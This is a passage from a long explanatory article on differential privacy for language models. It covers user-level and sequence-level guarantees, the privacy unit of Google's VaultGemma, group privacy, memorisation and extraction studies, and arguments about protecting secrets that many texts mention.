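| 8 | 28.51 | 28.32 | 27.00 | 27.02 |
| No privacy | 19.53 | 18.64 | 25.62 | 24.12 |

Sampling users usually gave better results than sampling examples, but never by more than 0.2 points of perplexity. The guarantee itself had a much larger effect, raising perplexity on Enron by 9 or 10 points even at ε = 8. The set-up may also partly explain the small gap between the methods, because when the program sampled examples, it repeated records from users who had too few.

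### Scale and cost in 2026

User-level DP has mostly been used to train small models. By September 2026, Google had used its new Gboard system only for models of up to 10 million parameters. It trains its larger keyboard models, such as the one that proofreads, on synthetic text instead, because training large models on phones would strain the system (Xu and Zhang, 2025, *Synthetic and federated*). Other models generate the synthetic text, and Google uses small models trained with user-level DP to identify the examples most like real typing.

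In a data centre, memory and time are the main obstacles. Developers usually split a large model across many processors, but common software for this cannot handle DP-SGD's separate gradients. In an experiment from *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026), every processor therefore had to hold the whole model. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on human preferences took six times as long as usual, and the model learned little from those preferences even at ε = 16.

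That was only example-level DP. Training that samples users needs a separate gradient for each user, so it probably faces similar difficulties. Clipping that uses less memory may help. *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (Ullah, Aketi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the length of each gradient instead of computing it exactly, and accounts for the error in the privacy analysis. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, this matched the results of ordinary DP-SGD while using much less memory.

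### Who wrote it?

User-level DP also requires a record of which texts belong to the same person, so that it can limit that person's influence, and many text collections lack one. Reddit posts have account names, and text typed on a phone can be grouped by device, but a web page often has no reliable author label. A forum thread may have dozens of authors, some using several pseudonyms, and other sites may copy their posts without names.

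Even the research datasets above don't always record who wrote each text. Charles and colleagues divided CC-News by web domain, so its 8,759 "users" are websites. BookSum has no author names, so Chua and colleagues used the book as the unit. Treating a website as a user gives strong protection to a journalist who writes only for that site, because the unit includes all of their work and their colleagues'. A freelancer's work published on ten sites is spread over ten units, so with ε = 4 per site, the freelancer would have a group guarantee of ε = 40. The developer can't correct this without knowing that the same person wrote for all ten sites. Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma*, a 1-billion-parameter model, has a sequence-level guarantee, which does not require author labels.

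Accounts and devices also don't correspond exactly to people. Xu and colleagues state that Gboard's unit is the device. If a family shares a tablet, the guarantee covers everything they type on it together, which is stronger than user-level DP. Someone who types on both a phone and a tablet has weaker protection if both take part in training, so ε = 4.49 for each device becomes 8.98 for the person. The guarantee also covers only one training run, so the privacy losses add up if the same phone's data is used to train several models.

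### Who loses text to the cap?

A cap on contributions affects prolific writers most. Sampling from the Enron emails with a cap of 10 discards all but 10 of the busiest sender's 5,049 records. A higher cap saves more text but requires more noise. In Chua and colleagues' tests with randomly selected records, the best perplexity came from a cap of 5 at ε = 1 and a cap of 10 at ε = 8. Charles and colleagues found that the median number of examples per user works well as a cap, which means about half of users lose some of their text.

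Sampling users avoids permanently discarding text, but it still limits a prolific writer's influence at each training step. This limit may suit a keyboard, since millions of people type similar things. It is a greater problem if a few experts wrote most of the useful material, or if the heaviest contributors are the people of interest, as in the WhatsApp study that rejected the user as its unit of protection.

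### When other people write about you

Even with perfect author labels, a user's guarantee covers only the texts the developer assigns to that user. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email in which Alice hopes Bob is recovering well from surgery. If each email is assigned to its sender, removing Bob's data leaves Alice's email in place. Likewise, removing Ana's data leaves Tom's reply to her in place. Group privacy can cover Ana and Tom together, but the guarantee weakens with each additional person who writes about her illness.

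Ganesh and colleagues propose assigning each email to its sender and all its recipients. Two datasets are then neighbours if they have the same list of senders and recipients and differ only in the text of emails that one person sent or received. All of that person's emails may change at once, so Tom's reply is now part of Ana's unit as well as his own. The definition doesn't protect the list itself, which could show that Ana wrote to a cancer clinic. They think a realistic attack based on this gap is unlikely, but they leave the question open.

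Capping contributions becomes harder because every email now counts toward the cap of everyone on it. In one of their examples, four people exchange five emails, and Bob is on four of them. With a cap of two emails per person, the program can keep at most two of Bob's emails, plus the one he isn't on. Finding the largest set of emails that stays within the cap is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

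Ganesh and colleagues use a shortcut that goes through the texts from those with the fewest people to those with the most, and keeps each one unless one of its people has already reached the cap. They tested this on 1.7 million abstracts of scientific papers, assigning each abstract to all the paper's authors. With a cap of three, the shortcut kept 475,831 abstracts, which was nearly 99% of the most that could be kept under that cap but less than a third of the data. It also favoured papers with few authors, which were less useful for training. The loss in accuracy was at least as large as that from dividing ε by about 1.4.

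This approach requires a record of everyone involved, which emails usually have. But if Tom emails his sister about Ana's lymphoma, the email lists only Tom and his sister. To include that email in Ana's unit, the developer would have to work out from the text that it is about her.

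## What does the guarantee of Google's VaultGemma model cover?

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with DP-SGD throughout pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Developers more often use DP only to fine-tune a model that was pretrained without it, which leaves the pretraining data unprotected. Google also published the model and its training settings, so outsiders can work out what the guarantee covers.

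VaultGemma still appears to be the largest openly available model with private pretraining. Google's model card claims this only as of the model's release, but in November 2026 Google DeepMind's *Gemma* page still called it "the world's most capable differentially private LLM" and listed no larger successor. Google has used differential privacy on larger models, but only for fine-tuning. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for private training, reports that Google engineers have fine-tuned models with several billion parameters, but the pretrained model it names is VaultGemma.

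### How Google trained it

Google DeepMind trained VaultGemma on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles as Gemma 2, an ordinary model, after filtering out some personal information. The program cut this text into about 12.7 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens. Each sequence is about 770 words long if other texts have as many tokens per word as Ana's email. Training took 100,000 steps, each with about 518,000 sequences and a noise level of σ ≈ 0.61.

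At each step, the program had roughly a 1 in 24,500 chance of picking any given sequence, and it picked each one about four times on average over the whole run. The reported ε accounts for these repeated picks, but not for a second copy of the same text elsewhere in the data.

Google DeepMind also trained VaultGemma on independently drawn data, as the privacy proof assumes, rather than on shuffled data. It started with a simpler way of loading data before switching to independent draws. These draws produce batches of varying size, so the program pads small batches and trims large ones to a fixed size, and the privacy calculation accounts for this.

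The noise made the model less capable. The table compares its scores with those of Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and those of the largest GPT-2 model, from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
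| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |

Google DeepMind concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. The gap between private and non-private models is widest on TriviaQA, the benchmark that depends most on remembering particular facts.

### One sequence of 1,024 tokens

VaultGemma's guarantee has ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and its unit is one sequence of 1,024 tokens. Two training sets are neighbours if they are identical except that one has a blank in place of one sequence. With ε = 2, an observer who starts at even odds that a sequence was in the training data can become at most about 88% certain that it was.

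VaultGemma's δ is about 1.4/n, where n is the number of sequences in the dataset, 12.7 billion. The usual advice is to set δ far below 1/n. Exceeding that probably matters little in practice, because the noise is Gaussian.

The training program sets the unit's boundaries. It splits long documents into several sequences and packs short ones together, so Ana's 40-token email would normally share a sequence with about 980 tokens of other people's writing. The guarantee compares the model with one trained on a blank in place of all 1,024 tokens. Removing only Ana's email replaces the sequence with a different one, which counts as two steps and gives ε = 4.

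Google chose sequences of 1,024 tokens mainly to save computation, which it used for larger batches. In its announcement, Google DeepMind calls the sequence a natural choice of privacy unit for this data and says user-level DP would be better where data maps clearly to users.

Some documents also occur more than once in the training data. Google weighted its sources by quality. It sampled documents from most sources fewer than three times, but a document could appear up to seven times. Google DeepMind states that repeated sequences count as separate privacy units. A document from a source that Google rated highly may therefore have weaker protection than one from a source it rated lower.

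The introduction to the same technical report is less precise, saying that private pretraining lets a model learn without being overly influenced by "any single document or user's data". The sequence-level guarantee directly covers a whole document, or everything a user wrote, only if that text fits into one sequence and enters the data once.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Google built it earlier, without DP, from other text and uses it in several models. A tokenizer's vocabulary depends on which strings were common in the text it learned from, so it can reveal something about that text.

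### When a text fills several sequences

The group privacy formula shows how quickly the protection weakens. For k sequences, VaultGemma's ε becomes 2k and its δ becomes

1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ × (e^(2k) − 1)/(e² − 1).

With k = 7, the fraction is about 188,000, which gives ε = 14 and δ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵. The last column of the table uses the earlier example of a nine-digit account number, which a model without access to it would guess with a probability of one in a billion.

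| Sequences with the number | ε | δ | Highest chance of producing it in one reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 in 130 million |
| 2 | 4 | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 in 18 million |
| 3 | 6 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 2.4 million |
| 7 | 14 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 820 |
| 12 | 24 | 0.46 | no limit |
| 13 | 26 | above 1 | no limit |

For the account number, the limit disappears at 11 sequences. At 13, δ exceeds 1 and the formula no longer limits anything.

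A short document that Google sampled seven times could reach the seventh row of such a calculation by itself, even if nobody had copied or quoted it. The guarantee is weaker for longer documents. A document of 3,000 tokens spans at least three sequences, and often four if it starts partway through one. Seven copies therefore span at least 21 sequences, for which the formula gives ε = 42 and a δ far above 1.

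The generic formula behind these figures ignores how the training run worked, so they do not mean that VaultGemma leaks such documents. Ganesh (2024) gets a tighter bound in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians* by calculating how many of the k items are likely to share a batch. Charles and colleagues applied the same approach to users.

A VaultGemma training batch usually contains none or one of any seven particular sequences. The chance that any of the 100,000 steps would pick two or more of them together is about 0.35%, so the worst case, in which a single batch includes the clipped gradients of all seven, would almost never occur.

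Ganesh also found a practical problem with the generic conversion, which the direct calculation avoids. To get a useful δ for a large group, a developer must start from an extremely small δ for one example, and the software may not be able to compute ε accurately at that value. For a run of 2,000 steps that each used 1% of the data, with σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, a widely used Google program returned an infinite ε for groups of nine or more.

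Google has published the noise level, batch size and number of steps for VaultGemma. Someone who also knew the exact number of sequences could calculate a tighter group guarantee, but the technical report gives only the figure for one sequence.

### Google's memorisation test

Besides the proof, Google DeepMind tested whether VaultGemma would repeat its training data. The researchers took about a million samples, spread evenly across the sources, and gave the model 50 tokens from each sample. They then compared its continuation with the next 50 tokens of the original. They counted an identical continuation as exact memorisation and one that differed by up to 10% as approximate memorisation.

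They detected neither kind of memorisation in VaultGemma, but found a measurable total in every ordinary Gemma model they tested. Newer Gemma models memorise less than older ones, but that cannot explain the result, because VaultGemma used the older design and training recipe from Gemma 2. Data filtering can't explain it either, because Gemma 2 had the same filters. VaultGemma's smaller size may have helped a little, since larger models tend to memorise more and even the smallest Gemma 2 has twice as many parameters.

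Finding no matches in a million samples is strong evidence about typical training text. If the samples were independent, the true match rate for such text is probably below three in a million. The result is weaker evidence about unusual text, such as a passage that hundreds of websites have copied, because a random sample may contain very little of it.

A test based on generated text can also miss things that a model has memorised. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested this on Llama 3.1 70B, an ordinary model, using *The Da Vinci Code*. They compared the probability the model gave to passages from the book with the highest probability it gave to passages from a newer book by the same author, which it could not have seen. By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely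 to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage.

### Facts that recur

Google DeepMind says in its announcement that, because the guarantee's unit is the sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact" if information about a fact occurs in only one sequence. Its answers will be statistically similar to those of a model that never saw the sequence. If many sequences contain relevant information, the model can generally provide it. Like any DP guarantee, this one also does not rule out the model working out a fact from other text.

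Google does not say how many sequences count as "many", and no single threshold would suit every fact. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) studied how repetition affects learning. They invented facts about the capitals of fictional places, repeated each one up to 60 times per pass through the data, and trained small GPT-2 models for 15 passes. Without DP, a pretrained model could learn a fact that occurred once per pass. With DP at ε = 13 or below, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 900 times in total.

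These numbers do not carry over directly to VaultGemma, which has a stricter ε and still answers some factual questions. Its dataset is far larger, so training can reach a low ε with much less noise relative to the total signal. But the experiment does show that DP can stop a model from learning a harmless fact just as effectively as a private one.

Ramesh and colleagues found signs of this in VaultGemma itself. They had several models write Wikipedia-style articles and measured the share of claims that the real articles supported:

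| Topics | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 49.4% | 27.7% |
| Science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 50.3% | 39.1% |
| Random articles | 22.0% | 26.6% | 28.7% | 17.6% |

The science articles were all written after 2020, so they were probably in VaultGemma's training data and could not have been in GPT-2's. Yet VaultGemma did about as badly as GPT-2 on them. Another language model judged the claims, and in a related experiment it agreed only imperfectly with human readers, so small differences in the table mean little. The gap between VaultGemma and the ordinary Gemma models is larger and appears for all three sets of topics.

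### Extracting text that occurs often

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (2026), Diwan, Wang and Alabi ran a test like Google's on text that a model was more likely to have memorised. They took 15,000 passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. Each passage was 100 tokens long and occurred at least five times in the Pile, where its opening was always followed by the same continuation. They excluded continuations that just repeated themselves or already appeared in the opening. After conversion to VaultGemma's tokens, 14,460 passages remained.

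The researchers gave each model the first half of a passage and checked whether it produced the second half. The table shows the percentage of passages for which it did.

| Model | Exact, one attempt | Within 10%, one attempt | Exact, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6 | 12.7 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7 | 18.2 | not reported |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9 | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6 | 21.2 | not reported |

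VaultGemma thus completed about 1,100 passages exactly on the first attempt. When the researchers asked for 75 tokens instead of 50, it still succeeded 4.3% of the time, compared with 7.8% for Gemma 2 2B.

Its rate was about 30% lower than those of the two smaller ordinary models, but DP may not account for the whole difference. Llama 3.2 1B is the same size as VaultGemma but was trained on different data. Gemma 2 2B was trained on similar data but has twice as many parameters, which usually increases memorisation.

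Diwan and colleagues could not check whether the passages were in VaultGemma's training data, which Google has not released. A model might also complete a passage it has never seen if the wording is predictable enough. Cooper and colleagues argue that a claim of memorisation therefore needs a comparison with similar text that the model cannot have seen. Diwan and colleagues did not include such a comparison.

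Their own results suggest that predictability is unlikely to explain all 1,100 completions. They tested OLMo 2 32B, an ordinary model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 newer ones. For 10-token continuations, it reproduced 7.54% of the old passages, and the estimated false-alarm rate was 1.84%. For 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single match that was later found in the training data. However, the Pile passages may include licences, software notices and other standard wording that is easier to predict than an encyclopedia article.

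One of VaultGemma's completions is hard to explain without memorisation. Given the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a 40-character code that looks random, the model produced the second half correctly. The chance of guessing those 20 characters is about one in 10²⁴, so the hash must have been in the training data in some form, though nothing suggests that it was private.

The second part of the study looked for personal details in the model's replies. The researchers wrote six openings, such as "Email address of {name} is", filled in one of ten common first names, and sent VaultGemma 200 prompts. They searched the web for any personal details the model produced and confirmed that two of the 200 replies matched real people. One reply named an employee of Westminster City Council in London and gave the correct employer and web address. Its email address also existed, but the researchers confirmed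 only the country code of the phone number.

This is weak evidence of a privacy failure. Diwan and colleagues call it uncalibrated, since they could not tell whether the model had memorised the details or combined common names with a familiar email format. The employee's name and job were already on public web pages. The 1% success rate is also unreliable, because six openings and ten names allow only 60 different prompts, and the model always gave the same reply to the same prompt.

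### Why both results fit the guarantee

Google's random samples and the passages from the Pile probably differ greatly in how often they occur. A typical sample may be in only one or a few sequences, where the guarantee is strong. A passage that occurs five times in the Pile may occur much more often in a 13-trillion-token dataset, and Google's sampling could then include each copy up to seven times. Even two copies included seven times each make 14 units, for which the group formula sets no limit. Removing duplicates before training would reduce this problem, at least for exact copies.

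The two tests can agree only if passages like those from the Pile were also very rare among Google's samples. If such passages had made up just one in 25,000 of Google's million samples, there would have been about 40 of them. Assuming VaultGemma completes 7.6% of such passages, Google would have found about three matches, but it found none. The technical report does not give the number of times the sampled texts occurred in the training data, so outsiders can't check this directly.

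The hash allows a more exact argument. If it had occurred in only five training sequences, the guarantee for that group of five would have an ε of 10 and a δ of about 3.8 × 10⁻⁷. A model trained without those sequences would have practically no chance of guessing the missing half, and multiplying that chance by e¹⁰ still leaves almost nothing. The limit therefore comes from δ, and VaultGemma could have produced the correct half with a probability of at most about 4 in 10 million. Even with 14,460 attempts at equally unpredictable passages, the chance of even one success would be under 1%.

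If Google carried out the training as described, the hash was therefore almost certainly in more than five sequences, so its extraction is compatible with the guarantee. Likewise, if VaultGemma reliably completed Ana Kowalczyk's unlisted phone number, many sequences probably contained it, perhaps because someone had posted it on a forum and other sites had copied the thread. The sequence-level guarantee would then offer her little protection, even though the number is just as private as it was in the first post.

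### Data added after pretraining

VaultGemma's guarantee covers only the text Google used for pretraining. In the model card, Google suggests fine-tuning the model on sensitive data in fields such as healthcare and finance. A hospital that did this would need a separate guarantee for its own records.

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) tested what happens without a privacy guarantee. They added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to a fine-tuning dataset, with each appearing between one and 50 times. They then gave each model the text that came before a contact detail and checked whether it produced the detail. The table shows how often this worked after fine-tuning without DP.

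| Model | 10 repetitions | 20 repetitions | 50 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | not stated | 6.3% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | near zero | 7.7% | 61.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 64.4% | 94.7% | not stated |

VaultGemma resisted extraction longer than the other models, but Gemma 3 1B, which was pretrained without DP, resisted almost as long. It is therefore unclear how much of VaultGemma's resistance came from DP. Nearly half of the details that occurred 50 times were still recoverable.

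When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned four models, including Gemma 2 2B, with DP-SGD at ε = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, they recovered nothing in 9,600 attempts. The guarantee treated each training example as a separate unit, so the group formula sets no limit once a detail occurs four times. In this experiment, however, DP-SGD protected details that were repeated more than 40 times.

Some of that protection came from the models learning less overall. With clipping but no noise, VaultGemma reached 64% accuracy on MNLI, a test in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With DP, its accuracy fell to 32%, about the same as random guessing among the three answers.

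## Why is it so hard to make the secret itself the unit?

A program can count sequences, documents and accounts, but Ana wants to hide the fact that she has lymphoma, no matter who writes it down. Ideally, that fact would be the privacy unit. In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) call this ideal "secret-level" DP and argue that it can't be achieved for ordinary language.

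The formula would stay the same. Let D be a training set that contains a secret, and let D′ be the same set without any trace of it. An algorithm has secret-level DP if the usual inequality holds between D and D′ for every secret. In principle, a training program could clip the combined effect of all the texts that contain a secret, as user-level training does with all of one user's texts. But someone first has to define D′, which means deciding what counts as a secret and which texts reveal it.

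### Secrets depend on context

A phone number is sensitive if it belongs to a private person but not if it belongs to a company. A fact can also be secret from only some people. In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, Bob texts a crisis hotline about his mental health. The counsellor may alert emergency services if Bob seems dangerous to himself or others, but must otherwise keep the conversation private.

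Brown and colleagues draw on contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It holds that sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the expectations of the setting the information came from. Five features define such a setting, and a change to any of them can change what people expect:

| Feature | In Ana's email | A change that would alter expectations |
|---|---|---|
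| Data subject | Ana | Ana writes about a colleague's illness instead |
| Sender | Ana | Her clinic tells Tom |
| Recipient | Tom | Her mother receives the email |
| Type of information | A diagnosis | The email gives only the date of the wedding |
| Transmission principle (the terms of sharing) | In confidence | Ana says Tom may tell anyone |

A public language model can give information meant for a particular recipient to anyone who asks. Whether that violates someone's privacy often depends on facts that aren't in the text, such as what Ana has already told her family.

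Text on the open web raises the same problem. One developer posted a name, address and phone number as contact details on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and researchers later extracted them from a language model. The developer had made the details public, but for a particular purpose.

Secrets also change over time. Journalists investigating the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about shell companies, kept their investigation secret until they published it, but they still have to protect their sources. A model trained before publication would therefore need a different list of secrets from one trained afterwards.

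### Alice's divorce

Even when everyone agrees that a fact is private, it can be hard to find in the data. In Brown and colleagues' main example, Alice texts Bob that she is getting a divorce, and Bob asks about custody of her children. In a separate conversation, he tells Charlie about the divorce. Suppose a developer tries to remove the divorce from the training data:

| What the developer removes | What still points to the divorce |
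|---|---|
| Alice's messages | Bob's question about custody and his message to Charlie |
| The whole conversation between Alice and Bob | Bob's message to Charlie |
| Bob's message to Charlie as well | Any later text that mentions a custody battle or calls Alice single |

The first removal matches user-level DP, and the second matches the broader unit that assigns each message to its sender and all its recipients. The broader unit still leaves out Bob's message to Charlie, because Alice neither sent nor received it. A model trained without Alice's unit could learn about the divorce from that message, so DP doesn't prevent a model trained with her unit from learning about it too.

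Bob asks about custody without mentioning a divorce. To see that his question is sensitive, a reader has to know when people usually discuss custody and which explanation best fits Alice. Bob could also leave out her name and write "Did you hear she's getting a divorce?" Even details with a standard format can be hard to spot, since people sometimes spell out the digits of a number or write an email address in words.

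It is also unclear how strong evidence must be to count as a trace of the secret. In Ana's email, "chemotherapy" nearly gives away her illness, while missing a wedding is only weak evidence of it. If the unit includes every text that is even slight evidence of lymphoma, it could cover much of what anyone has written about Ana, and hiding it would take a great deal of noise. If the unit includes only explicit mentions, a model may still infer the diagnosis from the rest. The developer has to choose a threshold, and the DP formula doesn't determine the right one.

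### A secret that 300 people know

Group privacy gives weaker protection to information that more people have written about, but widely shared information can still be private. Brown and colleagues give the example of the Panama Papers, an investigation that more than 300 journalists communicated about in secret for over a year. A model trained on their emails could have leaked the topic, or the names of suspects and sources.

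Suppose each of the 300 journalists counts as one user. The strictest of the published Gboard guarantees, ε = 0.994, would give the group an ε of about 298, which allows practically any leak. To bring the group's ε down to 2, a developer would need an ε of about 0.0067 per user, roughly 150 times stricter. Removing duplicates wouldn't solve the problem either, because the journalists would have described the same investigation in different words.

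No particular number of people makes a fact public. One person may tell a few relatives about an illness, while another tells a large support forum. A company may give its credit card number to more than a hundred employees and still need to keep it from everyone else. The group that knows a secret can also grow as people make friends or change jobs, so a developer cannot safely fix that group's size in advance.

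Some secrets belong to people who contributed no text. In the Enron emails, Brown and colleagues found an employee's message giving a coworker his wife's social security number. She didn't work at Enron. If each sender is a unit, the guarantee protects her number only as part of her husband's data.

Standard DP protects each unit whatever it contains, so nobody has to judge what is sensitive. This is a major advantage over data sanitisation, in which software searches for private details and deletes them. Secret-level DP would lose this advantage, because someone would have to find every trace of every secret before training. If they missed Bob's message to Charlie, the proof would still be valid, but it would apply to a unit that left out part of the secret. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train general-purpose models only on text that people intended for the public.

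### What did differential privacy promise?

Supporters of DP can reply that it was never meant to keep every secret. *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) describes DP as a promise that people who allow the use of their data in a study "will not be affected, adversely or otherwise," by doing so. Dwork gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. Her premiums would have risen whether or not she was in the study, so the harm came from the finding rather than from her participation.

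Dwork and Roth (2013), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, accept that people may know more about a smoker after such a study. They don't count this as a leak of the smoker's information, because the effect on the smoker is the same with or without the smoker's data.

There is a good reason not to promise more. In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a database should reveal nothing about a person that couldn't be learned without it. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that no useful database can meet this standard in general. They imagine someone who knows only that the radio host Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. If a database reveals that average, this person can work out Gross's exact height, even if she isn't in the database.

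The proof extends this idea to almost any useful database:

1. Take a secret and some answers that people can learn from the database but couldn't guess beforehand.
2. Turn the answers into a random-looking key, and use it to encrypt the secret.
3. Give the encrypted message to an observer. It is useless by itself, but once the observer has the answers, they can rebuild the key and read the secret.

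Dwork and Naor acknowledge that such an observer is "arguably contrived", but simpler cases can arise with language models. Suppose Tom's sister hears that Ana has the same illness as the main character of a novel. Any model that can summarise the novel would then reveal Ana's diagnosis to Tom's sister, even if its training data never mentioned Ana.

This result doesn't rule out secret-level DP, which guarantees less than Dalenius's standard. Secret-level DP compares a model with one trained on D′, a dataset in which nobody had mentioned the secret, and a model that knows the novel would pass that comparison. The difficulty is in describing D′.

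A second part of the defence is that a fact found in many people's data may be general knowledge. Dwork and Naor expect the protection to "disintegrate" as groups grow, because a statistical database is meant to reveal facts about large groups. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues made a similar argument about the US census in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021). Other researchers had predicted the ethnicity of about 5.8 million North Carolina voters from their surnames and addresses. Their predictions were as accurate with differentially private census data as with the older data, which they took as a sign that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy. Bun and colleagues answered that the predictions relied on patterns in the population. If a voter moved house, the prediction could change even though the voter's ethnicity had not.

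This argument works well for smoking and surnames, but not for Alice's divorce. If a model learned about the divorce from Bob's message to Charlie, it learned a fact about one person, and no pattern in the population would have revealed it. The same is true of the names in the Panama Papers emails. The number of texts that mention a fact is therefore a poor guide to whether it is general knowledge.

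The defence is stronger for secrets that only one user writes down. Brown and colleagues accept that DP is useful for a person's search history, which normally appears only in that person's data. User-level DP can also protect a private password file or a diary that nobody else quotes. They also think that training with DP protects privacy better than training the same model without it, and they note that actual leakage is often lower than the proven limit.

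In their guide to synthetic data, Ponomareva and colleagues say developers can essentially never achieve true person-level DP, since no dataset perfectly records which people each example concerns. In their example, members of a family all discuss one relative's illness. If the illness comes up in five users' data, group privacy still gives some protection. They advise developers to choose a unit by weighing the sensitivity of the data against the likely attacks, and to test for leaks that the unit doesn't cover.

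The group guarantee helps less when the secret is easier to guess. With ε = 1 per user, five users together have ε = 5, which allows a result to become about 148 times as likely. A random account number would still be well protected. But if a model trained without the five users' data would guess Ana's illness correctly once in a hundred replies, the limit for a model trained with their data exceeds 100%, so the guarantee gives no protection.

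### When other people's records reveal yours

DP's critics also point out that people's records often depend on one another. Kifer and Machanavajjhala (2011), in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*, argue that no method can provide both privacy and useful results without assumptions about how the data arose. In their example, Bob joins a social network and causes some of his friends to connect with each other. Deleting Bob's record leaves those connections in place. In their view, protecting Bob means hiding all the evidence that he took part, including those connections. Tom's reply to Ana likewise exists only because she wrote to him.

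In Arachchige and colleagues' example of the family of ten, either all ten members have a disease or none do. Suppose a program publishes the number of ill members, with random noise that gives ε = 1 and usually changes the count by about one. A result near 10 makes it almost certain that every member is ill, because it can be up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely if all are ill as if none are. Yet removing one member's record would only change the true count from 10 to 9. DP guarantees that each member's decision to take part makes little difference to the result, but the result still reveals that member's illness.

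In this case, a less informed observer learns more from the result. Someone who knew only that the family was either all ill or all healthy goes from uncertainty to near certainty, while someone who already knew that nine members were ill would have known about the tenth. DP's limit on an observer's odds is easiest to interpret for someone who already knows all the other records, and that person has the least to learn here.

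The DP inequality holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets, whether or not the records are correlated, so the definition does not assume independent records. Some researchers have wrongly concluded that it does, and *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) quotes several statements of this view. But independence does matter for the common interpretation of DP, that an observer can learn almost nothing about a person from the output.

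The paper's title suggests a way to reconcile the two positions by distinguishing causation from association. DP limits the effect of one person's record on the output, but the output can still be closely associated with that person's secret if other records carry the same information. The dispute has continued, and *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2025) lists several alternative definitions that account for how the data arose.

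Dwork is right that contributing her own text adds little risk for Ana, at least when ε is small, but Brown and colleagues are also right that this doesn't keep her illness secret, because she can withhold her own emails but not Tom's. Dwork also distinguishes the problem DP addresses from control over who receives information and for what purpose. Contextual integrity is about that control, which a guarantee about participation can't replace.

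### Facts that nobody wants to hide

A unit that ignores content can also protect too much. An obscure scientific finding that appears in one sequence gets the same protection as Ana's diagnosis, although nobody wants to hide the finding.

Ramesh and colleagues measured this effect in their 2026 study. Besides testing VaultGemma, they fine-tuned GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles, using sequences of 512 tokens as the unit. Of these articles, 124 were about AI and 231 about science, and all 355 were absent from GPT-J's original training data. The researchers then scored the model as they had scored VaultGemma, by the share of its claims that the real articles supported:

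| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Fine-tuning without DP improved accuracy by four or five points, and DP removed most of that gain. On the AI articles, the model with ε = 8 did slightly worse than before fine-tuning, but the difference may be due to chance.

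Five graduate students also checked claims from a sample of the AI articles. Among articles that had scored well on the automatic test, the real articles supported 54% of claims from the model without DP and 32% from the model with ε = 16. Among those that had scored badly, they supported 19% and 9%. The sample covered only 30 topics, but the model without DP did better, as it had in the automatic test.

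The models with DP wrote false statements in place of what they had failed to learn, rather than leaving it out. Ramesh and colleagues found that DP spread the models' predictions over more possible next tokens, which may make a wrong name or date more likely. In a much simpler model trained on invented facts, adding more noise steadily increased the share of false statements.

Perplexity, which researchers often use to measure how much DP degrades a model, may not reveal this problem. GPT-J often had lower (better) perplexity on the science topics when fine-tuned with ε = 16 than without DP, but it made fewer supported claims. The damage was mostly limited to new information, and DP fine-tuning did not noticeably affect what GPT-J had learned in its original training.

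The study also gives some support to DP's defenders. In the experiment with invented capitals, the models trained at ε = 13 did not learn even the facts that appeared 60 times in the data. The group formula gives an ε of 780 for 60 units, which is no meaningful protection, yet a secret repeated that often might have been safe too. But the experiment was small, with five facts at each level of repetition.

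### Can someone just list the secrets?

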